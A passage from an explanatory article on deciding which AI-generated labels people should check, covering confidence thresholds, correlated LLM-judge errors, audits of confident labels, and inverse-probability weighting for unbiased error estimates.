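The model was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, while the workers' majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 uncertain sentences, the workers scored 71.3% and the model only 60.5%. Combining the two gave 89.3%, because the workers were better where the model was unsure. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

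The reviewers' accuracy also depended on what they were shown. When they saw the model's search results and quoted evidence, their majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict led them to follow it when it was wrong. In a later round, when the reviewers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the verdict, reasoning and confidence score made them less accurate than showing them nothing. So hiding the model's verdict seems the safer default.

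### Setting the threshold

A human label is worth buying when it prevents more harm than it costs. Let m be the model's chance of error at a given confidence, h the person's chance of error, c the cost of a human label and L the cost of a wrong one. Keeping the model's label costs mL on average, and asking a person costs c + hL. The developer should therefore ask a person when

m > h + c/L.

Suppose a human label costs $1, a wrong label costs $10 and people are wrong 5% of the time. It is then cheaper to have people judge any item on which the model has more than a 15% chance of error. If the model's confidence scores match its real accuracy, those are the items on which its confidence is below 85%. If a wrong label costs $100 instead, that threshold rises to 94%.

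| Model's confidence | Items | Model's error rate | Model's errors | People's errors at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 2% | 12 | 30 |
| Medium | 200 | 10% | 20 | 10 |
| Low | 200 | 30% | 60 | 10 |

If each wrong label costs $10, paying people $200 to judge the low-confidence items prevents 50 errors, worth $500. Paying another $200 for the medium-confidence items prevents only 10 errors, worth $100. People would add errors in the high-confidence group. The model's average error rate is 9.2%, below the 15% needed to justify human review, so a developer who looked only at the average would send nothing to people. To decide which items to send, developers need the error rate at each level of confidence, which they can estimate by having people label a sample from each group.

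Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, use a simpler rule. One model labels the data, a second estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people review the labels rated most likely to be wrong. The ideal share for people to review is one minus the first model's accuracy. On a set of images that GPT-4o labelled with 88.48% accuracy, people would review 11.52%. Across six datasets, the share ranged from 9.6% to 33.8%.

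This is the smallest share that could correct every error, but it would do so only if the second model identified the errors perfectly. In the example above, people would review 92 items. If all came from the low-confidence group, about 28 would be errors, leaving 64 errors uncorrected. Lin and colleagues recommend reviewing more than the ideal share. In their tests, adding a 10% buffer nearly closed the remaining gap in the trained models' accuracy on four of the six datasets. The rule also ignores how serious an error is, so it gives the same share for holiday photographs as for dangerous medical advice.

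Models trained on GPT-4o's labels alone scored between 2.9 and 10.2 percentage points below models trained on human labels. Even without the buffer, human review and a training method that corrects for the selection cut the gap to below two points on five of the six datasets. All the tasks were classification or yes/no questions with a known answer, which makes errors easier to define than in preference comparisons.

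### Mixing human and machine labels in preference data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a system in which people and LLMs share the labelling of preference comparisons, drawn from 40 million public pairs. In the first stage, annotators checked a small set of pairs, and the researchers tested a reward model on them. They then searched the unchecked pairs for similar ones, taking up to eight for each wrong prediction and fewer for each correct one, from four if the model had been 55% confident to one if it had been 95% confident. LLM judges labelled the new pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples in their prompts. After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs.

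The second stage used no people. In one of its filters, a pair kept its existing label if the reward model gave that label more than a 50% chance of being right, and LLM judges decided the rest. This threshold caught only labels that the reward model disagreed with, so a label rated 51% likely to be right was kept without further review.

Curation mattered much more than volume. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the reward model over the one trained on the initial data. In a single-round test, filtering by LLM judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3.

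The information and tools annotators had also made a difference. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Those who also had notes on what a good response needed raised it by 1.1 points, and those who could also use search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2. This suggests that careful checks help more than quick ones, although the test did not control for total hours.

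*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) combined checked labels with a model's own labels on reasoning problems. The model answered each problem eight times. The system then paired a response that gave the most common final answer, labelled as preferred, with one that gave the least common, labelled as rejected. Confidence was the share of responses that gave the most common answer. In each round, the system sent 300 pairs for checking and used the model's own labels for the confident pairs among the rest.

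After four rounds, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems had risen from 23.5% to 43.6%. The best competing method, which trained only on checked labels, reached 39.4%. Xu and colleagues' method did worse at first on MATH, a harder set. After one round, accuracy had risen from 4.6% to 8.5%, compared with 11.4% when the researchers chose pairs to check at random and discarded the rest. They think the model was too weak to label its own answers reliably. Their method overtook the others in the third round.

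They also prove a result that implies N machine labels with error rate ε are worth about N(1 − 2ε)² correct ones. By this formula, 10,000 labels are worth 6,400 correct ones if 10% are wrong, but only 400 if 40% are wrong. The proof assumes that errors are random, so it doesn't cover a model that always picks the longer response.

### Whose preferences people are asked about

Routing also determines whose opinions a developer collects. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Should We Listen to More?* using personas, profiles of individuals with different tastes. A small model predicted which of two responses each persona would prefer. The researchers had to choose which 20% of the predictions to replace with true labels.

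They estimated the error in each prediction by comparing it with the predictions of three other models. If p is the small model's probability that a persona prefers the first response, and μ is the average probability from the other three, the expected squared error is

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

When the small model is undecided (p = 0.5), s is 0.25. When it is 95% confident but the others give the same response only a 30% chance, s is 0.63, so the confident prediction has a higher priority for checking. Routing by the small model's confidence alone would give the undecided case higher priority.

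Ding and colleagues then gave double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of the personas, and that tenth received more than a third of the labels. The quality score of its labels, based on squared error and out of 100, rose by 9 to 10 points. The average score fell both across all personas and for the tenth with the least accurate labels.

A second setting gives more weight to people whose preferences the data represents poorly. At the strength used, the same expected error counts about 1.8 times as much for a persona with a quality score of 77 as for one with a score of 90. With the chosen group's weight still doubled, this setting raised the score of the worst-served tenth by 1.2 to 1.5 points, but the chosen group did somewhat worse.

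With both settings on, models trained on the mixed labels closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on predictions alone and training on true labels alone. Choosing labels by the small model's uncertainty, with the same weights, closed only 40% to 49%. The weights had little effect after training. In the two datasets where the researchers varied them, no average score for familiar personas changed by more than 0.13 points. Although the allocation greatly changed whose labels were accurate, it hardly changed whose preferences the final model could predict. These training experiments used synthetic preferences, so the effects on real groups could be larger or smaller.

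### Confident mistakes

A model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. In the DeepMind experiment, the fact-checking model made about 236 errors. About 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people, and the other 125 were in sentences where the model's confidence was above the threshold. Perfect reviewers could therefore have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

This can happen even when confidence scores are accurate. Only 7.6% of the model's labels above the threshold were wrong, but there were 1,638 of them. When most items look easy, they can produce more errors in total than the few that look hard, even at a lower error rate.

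*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem at the online retailer Wayfair, where a system checks whether a photo can serve as a product's main image under 11 rules. A Gemini model gave the right verdict on 68.0% of photos, or 69.3% when it reasoned first. The router sent 21.7% of photos to people and reached 82.8% accuracy, although this counts every human answer as correct. On that assumption, sending the same share at random would have given about 76%, so choosing which photos to send added roughly seven percentage points.

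Both versions of the model failed on 20.9% of the photos, and about 47% of those were not sent to people. The models gave the wrong verdict on about 22% of all the photos left to them. A simpler router that relied on the models' stated confidence did almost as well, with 82.0% accuracy and 20.0% of photos sent to people.

The two versions never failed on the same photo when applying objective rules, such as whether a person appears in it, but both failed on 17.4% of photos when judging whether the product was the main focus. Reviewers also sometimes disagree about rules like this one, so some of these photos resemble contested comparisons, and counting every human answer as correct probably makes the result look better than it is.

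One remedy is to search for errors among the confident labels. Xu and colleagues built a system that looks for problems on which the model's answers agree but whose internal representations are far from those of problems it has already solved correctly. In the last round with Llama 3 8B, 83% to 87% of the answers found this way were wrong, compared with 70% to 74% of the least consistent answers from the same confident group. These rates describe the most suspicious answers from a weak model, so they are poor estimates of how often confident answers are wrong in general.

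### When a second model makes the same mistake

Asking another model to check the confident labels helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the errors of nine LLM judges on about 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

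All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. If the judges gave the same wrong label on each of the 51, their unanimous verdicts were wrong 15% of the time. About half of the wrong labels on those 51 items were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of all items.

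Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) show in *JABER* how repeated checks can create false certainty. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test of how well LLM judges match human preferences, later judgements supported the first label 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong, so agreement was almost useless for telling which labels were correct.

Suppose the first label has an 80% chance of being right and three more judges agree with it. At the LLMBar rates, the label's chance of being right is still about 80%. A developer who assumed the judges were independent and each 80% accurate would calculate it as 99.6%.

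Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Without bias, a judge supports a right label with probability σ(w) and a wrong one with probability σ(−w). A shared bias towards the wrong label, such as a preference for long responses, changes the second probability to σ(−w + d). If w is 1, judges support right labels 73% of the time and wrong ones 27% of the time. A bias of d = 2 raises the second figure to 73% as well, so repeating the checks can't distinguish a wrong label favoured by the bias from a right label that isn't. They prove that whenever d is larger than w, a method that treats the checks as independent assigns the wrong label an ever higher probability of being right as checks are added.

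The solution is to get evidence that the bias doesn't affect. In a fact-checking experiment, Yang and colleagues gave two models a background account that was sometimes false. One account dated the publication of *The Hobbit* to 22 September 1937, a day late, which led both models to support the wrong label. The researchers' system estimated that this label had a 75.6% chance of being right, but still asked a third model, which had not seen the account. That model searched for its own evidence and gave the right answer.

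The system labelled all 40 test claims correctly, while a version that ignored shared bias labelled 39 correctly. The system did no better than a version that fixed the order of its checks in advance. On another dataset, LLMJudge, later judgements supported correct labels about 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Developers therefore need to measure how informative a second model is on their own data.

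### Auditing the confident labels

People can provide the independent check only if they see some of the confident items, so routing needs an audit. If people check 300 randomly chosen confident labels and find no errors, the developer can be 95% sure that fewer than about 1% of such labels are wrong. At the DeepMind model's error rate of 7.6%, measuring the rate to within two percentage points would take about 670 checks.

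The sample has to be random. If a second model chooses which labels to audit, people won't see the mistakes that both models share. Auditors should also judge without seeing the model's verdict.

Ordinary reviewers may not be accurate enough to audit a model's confident labels. Suppose there are two possible labels, the model is wrong on 8% of the items it labels confidently, an auditor is wrong on 10% of them, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 16.4% of these items, and the auditor will be wrong in more than half of those cases. An expert should therefore settle the disagreements before the developer counts them as model errors.

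An audit measures errors but leaves most of them in place. In the DeepMind experiment, a random audit of 300 confident labels would have found only about 23 of the 125 errors. Developers can use the results to tell whether the threshold is too low or one group's preferences are mislabelled unusually often, and to correct averages that the routing has distorted. Most audited labels will be right, so some of the oversight budget will always go to judgements that look obvious.

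### Labels, hours and fees

The savings reported in these studies are hard to compare because the studies use different measures of effort. In several of them, nobody did any new labelling.

| Study | Material | Source of the "human" labels | Effort counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Sentences written by AI | Paid online workers | Hours of rating |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Preference comparisons | Annotators using search and AI tools | Time and cost per pair |
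| Lin and colleagues | Images, short texts and questions about images | Labels already in the datasets | Share of items |
| Lyu and colleagues | Product photos | Reviews done before launch | Share of items |
| Ding and colleagues | Preferences of personas | Labels already in the datasets | Number of labels |
| Xu and colleagues | Reasoning problems | GPT-5 with the correct answers | Number of labels |
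| Yang and colleagues | Factual claims | Models at every step | Fees for using the models |

Lin and colleagues report saving up to 90% of human costs, by which they mean that people would label about 90% fewer items. The saving in time is probably smaller, because the remaining items tend to be harder. In the DeepMind experiment, workers rated 25.2 sentences an hour from the full set and 14.2 an hour in a later round of less certain ones. At those speeds, the 280 routed sentences made up 15% of the labels but would have taken 26% of the hours. Difficulty may explain only part of the slowdown, since most workers in the later round also had to read material from the model.

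The saving in money can be even smaller if the hard items need specialists. At the earlier estimates of 78 cents for an easy comparison and $10.50 for a hard one, 850 easy comparisons and 150 hard ones would cost about $2,240. Giving all the easy ones to a model would remove 85% of the human labels but only about 30% of the cost, before paying for an audit.

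## How selection biases the data, and how to correct it

When people judge mainly the hard items, the average of their labels doesn't represent the whole set. A team can correct this by selecting items at random with known, unequal probabilities and weighting each label by the inverse of its item's probability. With this design, people still label many items that look easy.

Suppose a model has labelled 10,000 items. Of these, 8,000 look easy, and 1% of their labels are wrong. The other 2,000 look hard, and 40% of theirs are wrong. That makes 80 + 800 = 880 errors, a true error rate of 8.8%. A team that checked only the hard items would find an error rate of 40%.

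The team can collect 1,000 human labels, which we assume for now are always right. If it draws the items uniformly, about 800 will be easy and 200 hard. The standard error is √(0.088 × 0.912 / 1,000), or 0.90 percentage points, ignoring a small correction for drawing from a finite set.

### The best split

A better design fixes the number of labels in each group, then multiplies each group's error rate by its share of the items. Let W_h be the share of items in group h, n_h the number of labels it gets and σ_h the standard deviation of its results. For a yes/no result with error rate p, σ = √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.099 for the easy group and 0.490 for the hard one. The variance of the overall estimate is

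Σ W_h²σ_h² / n_h.

One more label in a group lowers this by about W_h²σ_h² / n_h². If the label costs c_h, the reduction per dollar is W_h²σ_h² / (c_h n_h²). At the best split this is equal in every group, because otherwise the team could do better by moving money from one group to another. Solving for n_h gives the allocation rule:

n_h ∝ W_hσ_h / √c_h.

Each group's share of the labels is therefore proportional to its size times its standard deviation, divided by the square root of the cost per label. With equal costs, this rule is called Neyman allocation. In the example, it assigns 448 labels to easy judgements and 552 to hard ones, with a standard error of 0.56 points. A uniform sample would need about 2,500 labels to reach the same standard error.

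Even this design spends 45% of its labels on items that look easy. The easy group is four times as large as the hard one, so a small mistake in estimating its error rate has a large effect on the total.

The share of labels that go to easy items can be higher still when those labels cost less than hard ones. At the earlier estimates of 78 cents for an easy judgement and $10.50 for a hard one, the 448/552 split costs about $6,150. Spending the same amount on about 1,430 easy labels and 480 hard ones would put three-quarters of the labels on easy items and cut the standard error to 0.49 points.

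### Inverse-probability weighting

In the 448/552 split, each easy item has a 5.6% chance of selection and each hard item a 27.6% chance. The team would expect to find about 4.5 errors among the easy items and 221 among the hard ones, for a raw error rate of 22.5%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the item's chance of selection. Each easy label then represents 17.9 items and each hard one 3.6, which brings the expected total back to 880 errors.

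This works because an item with result y and selection chance π contributes y/π if it is selected and nothing if it isn't, so its average contribution is π × y/π = y. The chance can differ between items, as long as it is above zero for every item and the team knows it.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine these weights with the model's own labels. Their estimate of an average, such as the share of responses that are unsafe, is

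(1/n) Σ [f(x_i) + (y_i − f(x_i)) ξ_i / π(x_i)].

Here f(x_i) is the model's label for item i, y_i is the human label, and ξ_i is 1 if a person labelled the item and 0 if not. The first term averages the model's labels over every item, and the second uses the human labels to estimate and remove the model's errors. A bad model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

The best chance of selecting an item is proportional to the square root of the model's expected squared error on that item. For yes/no labels, an item the model has a 40% chance of getting wrong should be about 6.3 times as likely to be selected as one with a 1% chance. In experiments on survey, census and protein data, the method saved 80% or more of the labels that standard methods needed in the best cases. Those standard methods did not use model predictions, so part of the saving comes from the predictions rather than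 from the choice of items.

The best items to label also depend on what is being estimated. The 448 easy labels are enough for the overall error rate, but they measure the easy group's own 1% rate with a standard error of 0.47 points, nearly half the rate itself. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, fit the selection rule to the quantity being estimated. One test used chest X-rays to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below 40. An error affects this comparison more if it is in a smaller group, or in one where the condition is very rare or very common. Their method was as accurate as random sampling without predictions would have been with nearly three times as many labels. A team comparing a model's safety in two languages has a similar problem if one language is much rarer in its data.

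### Zero chances and tiny chances

With a fixed confidence threshold, items above the threshold have no chance of human review. If the team assumes that this easy group contains no errors, it will estimate an overall error rate of 8.0%, which is close to the truth. But if the easy group's error rate rose to 10%, the true overall rate would be 16% and the estimate would still be 8.0%. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the bias equals the skipped items' contribution to the average, which no weighting of the other labels can recover.

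Giving easy items a tiny chance of selection avoids this bias but makes the estimate unstable. Suppose the model is overconfident and estimates the easy group's error rate at 0.08% instead of 1%. If the team samples in proportion to the model's estimated chance of error, only about 8 of the 1,000 labels go to easy items, and each represents 1,000 items. In 92% of samples, those 8 items include no errors, so the team estimates an overall error rate of about 8.0% and calculates a standard error of only 0.3 points. In nearly all the other samples, they include one error, and the estimate jumps to about 18%. The estimates are right on average, but their real standard error is 2.8 points, three times that of uniform sampling.

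Sampling in proportion to the chance of error is a poor rule even when the model's estimates are exact. It gives 91 easy labels and 909 hard ones, with a standard error of 0.90 points, the same as uniform sampling. The two standard errors are equal whenever the estimates are exact. If μ is the overall error rate and n the number of labels, the rule sets n_h = nW_hp_h/μ, and the variance formula then gives μ(1 − μ)/n, which is the variance of a uniform sample.

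| Design | Easy labels | Hard labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | About 800 | About 200 | 0.90 |
| Numbers fixed in proportion to group size | 800 | 200 | 0.75 |
| Best split at equal cost | 448 | 552 | 0.56 |
| In proportion to the true chance of error | 91 | 909 | 0.90 |
| In proportion to an overconfident model's estimate | 8 | 992 | 2.83 |
| Hard items only | 0 | 1,000 | Easy group unmeasured |

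Zrnic and Candès use a proportional score for yes/no labels, but they mix the resulting chances with uniform ones. An equal mix, their default when items arrive one at a time, works well here. It gives about 445 easy labels and 555 hard ones with the accurate proportional rule, and 404 and 596 with the overconfident version. The standard error is 0.56 points in both cases.

In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use the data to decide how to mix uniform sampling with sampling based on the model's uncertainty. They label an initial batch, estimate from it where the model makes errors, and move closer to uniform sampling when that estimate is unreliable. They tested this on three text-labelling tasks, using confidence scores that GPT-4o gave for its own labels. Sampling by those scores alone often gave wide margins of error, but the mix was almost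 never worse than either method alone.

### When model labels are worth paying for

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, also count the cost of the model's labels. If people check a fixed share of items at random, the best share is

√[(c_model / c_human) × E / (V − E)],

where E is the model's average squared error and V is the variance of the human labels. Suppose a model label costs one cent, a human label costs a dollar, and half of the items are unsafe, so V is 0.25. With the model wrong 8.8% of the time, people should check about 7% of the items.

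If only 5% of items are unsafe, V falls to 0.0475, which is less than E. The model is then less accurate than a rule that labels everything safe. With random checking, the model's labels aren't worth using, and people should judge every item in the sample.

The model's labels can still be useful if the team knows where they are reliable. Under the best rule in this example, people judge every hard item and about 23% of the easy ones, which gives the same precision as human labels alone for about 62% of the cost. Angelopoulos and colleagues likewise find that choosing which items people judge helps most when difficulty varies widely. If the model is about equally reliable everywhere, having people judge a fixed share of items at random works just as well.

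### Active testing

Active testing applies these ideas to measuring a model's performance on a test. It uses a surrogate, a model that takes less compute to run, to choose which test items are worth labelling. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that the surrogate could be smaller than the model being tested and didn't need updating as labels came in. They also give a way to estimate from a single run how well the method is working.

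Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a version for written answers in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. A weaker model answers each question ten times, and the more its answers differ in meaning, the harder the method rates the question. The method puts questions on which all ten answers agree in one group and divides the rest into groups by difficulty. It then samples at random within each group and weights the results by group size.

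Their allocation rule is deliberately cautious. It replaces the unknown standard deviation with √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75, where p is the average share of the ten answers that agree. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so no group is sampled at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. Adding 0.75 to the standard deviations in the worked example would give about 733 easy labels and 267 hard ones, with a standard error of 0.67 points. That is worse than the best split but much better than a uniform sample, and it doesn't require knowing the error rates precisely.

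On four benchmarks, using Qwen and GPT-5.4 models, the method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than uniform sampling for the same precision. The best split in the worked example would save about 61%, but real difficulty signals rarely separate easy items from hard ones that clearly. Two versions that weighted each item individually did no better than uniform sampling. When a question was easy for the weaker model but not for the tested model, its large weight could dominate the estimate. Sampling by group reduces this risk because items in the same group share a weight.

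### Training a model on selected data

Weights that correct an estimate do not always improve a trained model. Farquhar and colleagues studied active learning, in which a model's current state determines which examples to label next. Of the 15 most-cited papers they checked on active learning for image neural networks, only two mentioned the bias this selection causes, and neither corrected it.

Their correction handles items drawn one after another without replacement. If M items are drawn from N, the weight of the m-th is

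v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1],

where q_m is the chance that the item had of being chosen at that step. Under uniform sampling, every weight is 1. When drawing 1,000 items from 10,000, a first item that was three times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling gets a weight of about 0.4.

The weights improved linear regression, which fits a straight line. Active learning had picked many unusual points, and without weights these pulled the line away from the typical ones. But for image classifiers with about 80,000 parameters, weighted training gave similar or slightly worse results. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its error look too low, while choosing hard examples makes the error look too high. The weights remove only the second bias, so it no longer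 offsets the first.

Selecting comparisons by their prompts and responses does not change how likely people are to prefer one response to the other in a given pair. A reward model that could represent those probabilities exactly would therefore need no weights, given enough data. Real reward models cannot do this exactly, but they are far more flexible than a straight line, so it is hard to predict whether weights will help. A developer can train one model with weights and one without, and compare them on a random test set. If the test items were actively selected instead, Farquhar and colleagues recommend weighting them.

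### Splitting a budget between labels and comparisons

A team can also choose what to ask about each item. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, consider a case in which two models have each guessed a value, such as how polite a message is. A person can say which guess is closer or, for a higher price, give the true value, which also settles the comparison. The paper's method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning, decides which items get the true value, which get only the comparison and which get neither.

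They prove that some full labels are necessary whenever full labels carry information that comparisons lack. For example, if the guesses are 12 and 14 and the true value is 20, a comparison shows that 14 is closer but not that both are far too low. As the share of full labels falls towards zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit.

Comparisons are worth collecting when they provide more information per unit of cost than full labels. If a full label adds ten units of information and a comparison adds two, the best mix includes some comparisons once a full label costs more than five times as much as a comparison. This condition applies to the simpler version of the method, which ignores differences between items.

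Dong and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. At the same budget, it gave narrower margins of error than buying only full labels, and the margins contained the true value about as often as they should. But the researchers calculated the comparisons from the human ratings, so every comparison was correct. Comparisons made by people would be noisier and therefore less useful.

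### Judge biases that selection exposes

Selection can also undo an earlier correction to an LLM judge. Suppose a judge overstates people's preference for long answers by 10 percentage points on coding prompts and understates it by 10 points on casual ones. In a reference set with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the judge looks unbiased. If active selection then picks 80% coding prompts and 20% casual ones, the judge overstates the preference by 6 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10).

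Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, account for this problem when choosing comparisons by estimating people's preferences and the judge's bias together. A comparison is less useful if preferences and bias predict the same result. For example, if the more accurate response is also the longer one in every selected pair, the judge's choices can't show whether it values accuracy or length. Their rule reduces the information credited to each set of comparisons to account for this overlap. In the simplest case, with one number for preferences and one for bias, the information left is A − C²/D, where A is the information about preferences, D is the information about bias and C is the overlap. If A and D are both 1 and C is 0.9, only 0.19 remains.

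They tested the rule on 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 judges and 15 combinations of human and judge budgets. They used the estimated preferences to build a policy for choosing responses, and mainly measured how far it fell short of a policy built from a separate set of human votes. The shortfall was 29.1% smaller than with an otherwise identical method that ignored the overlap when choosing comparisons.

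| How comparisons were chosen | Shortfall (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Same method, ignoring the overlap | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| By entropy (most uncertain outcome) | 13.42 | 57.10% |

Choosing by entropy did much worse than choosing at random, and even worse than the starting model, whose shortfall was 8.86. Choosing by uncertainty alone is therefore risky when a biased judge supplies many of the labels. But the differences in predicting individual human choices were tiny, and the main measure depends on a model of preferences fitted to other votes. The new rule also needs enough past data to learn the judge's biases. In a simulation with little past data, it did worse than the version that ignored the overlap.

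### Discarding labels after the fact

All these corrections require an item's chance of selection to depend only on what the team knew before labelling. Discarding items because annotators disagreed breaks this condition, since selection then depends on the labels. NVIDIA did this when it left pairs on which annotators disagreed widely out of HelpSteer3.

Suppose two people check each item in the 448/552 split, and the team drops every hard item on which they disagree. If they disagree on half of the model's errors but only a tenth of its correct labels, about 110 errors and 298 correct labels remain in the hard group. Its error rate appears to be 27% instead of 40%, and the overall estimate falls from 8.8% to 6.2%. Collecting more labels would make the team more confident in this wrong estimate without correcting it. The selection weights don't correct it either, because they leave out each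 item's chance of surviving the filter.

A team that wants cleaner training data can leave disputed items out of training but keep them in its estimates, and have an expert settle them. Excluding an annotator who fails test questions with known answers does less harm if items were assigned at random, because the exclusion then has little to do with which items were hard.

Careless checking causes a different bias. If reviewers catch only 80% of the model's errors and never reject a correct label, the estimate in the example falls to about 7.0%. Yin and colleagues correct for this by also dividing by the reviewers' chance of catching an error. A team could estimate that chance by planting realistic errors and measuring the share that reviewers catch.

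### A procedure for a team

1. Decide what to estimate and for which items, such as the error rate across everything the model labelled last month. If a subgroup matters separately, give it its own target.

2. Group the items using only what is known before human labelling, such as the model's confidence, the topic and the language.

3. Set aside part of every batch's labels for a permanent random sample. It should be drawn uniformly from all items, including the most confident ones, and never used for training. With 200 of the 1,000 labels, this sample alone would estimate the 8.8% rate with a standard error of 2.0 points, falling to about 0.6 points after ten similar batches. It costs little precision. If the other 800 labels follow the best split and the team pools all 1,000, the standard error rises only from 0.56 to 0.57 points.

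4. Estimate each group's error rate from the random sample and past labels, then divide the remaining labels by the allocation rule. Set a minimum for every group. A first random sample of 200 would include about 160 easy items, and one time in five none of them would be wrong. The rule would then give the easy group no further labels.

5. Choose the items within each group at random, and record every item's chance of selection, including the items that nobody labels. Without this record, nobody can calculate the weights later.

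6. Keep every human label, including those on disputed items, and record who gave it and how long it took. The times show whether the cost figures in the allocation rule are right.

7. Calculate the weighted estimate and compare it with the random sample's. If they differ by more than chance would explain, look for an error in the recorded chances or the weights. Compare the random sample with earlier batches too. If the easy group's error rate rose from 1% to 5%, the 160 easy items would contain about eight errors instead of one or two.

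8. When training on the selected labels, try it with and without weights, and use the permanent random sample to choose between the resulting models. Because this choice favours whichever model happened to do well on that sample, use the next batch's random sample to report the chosen model's performance.
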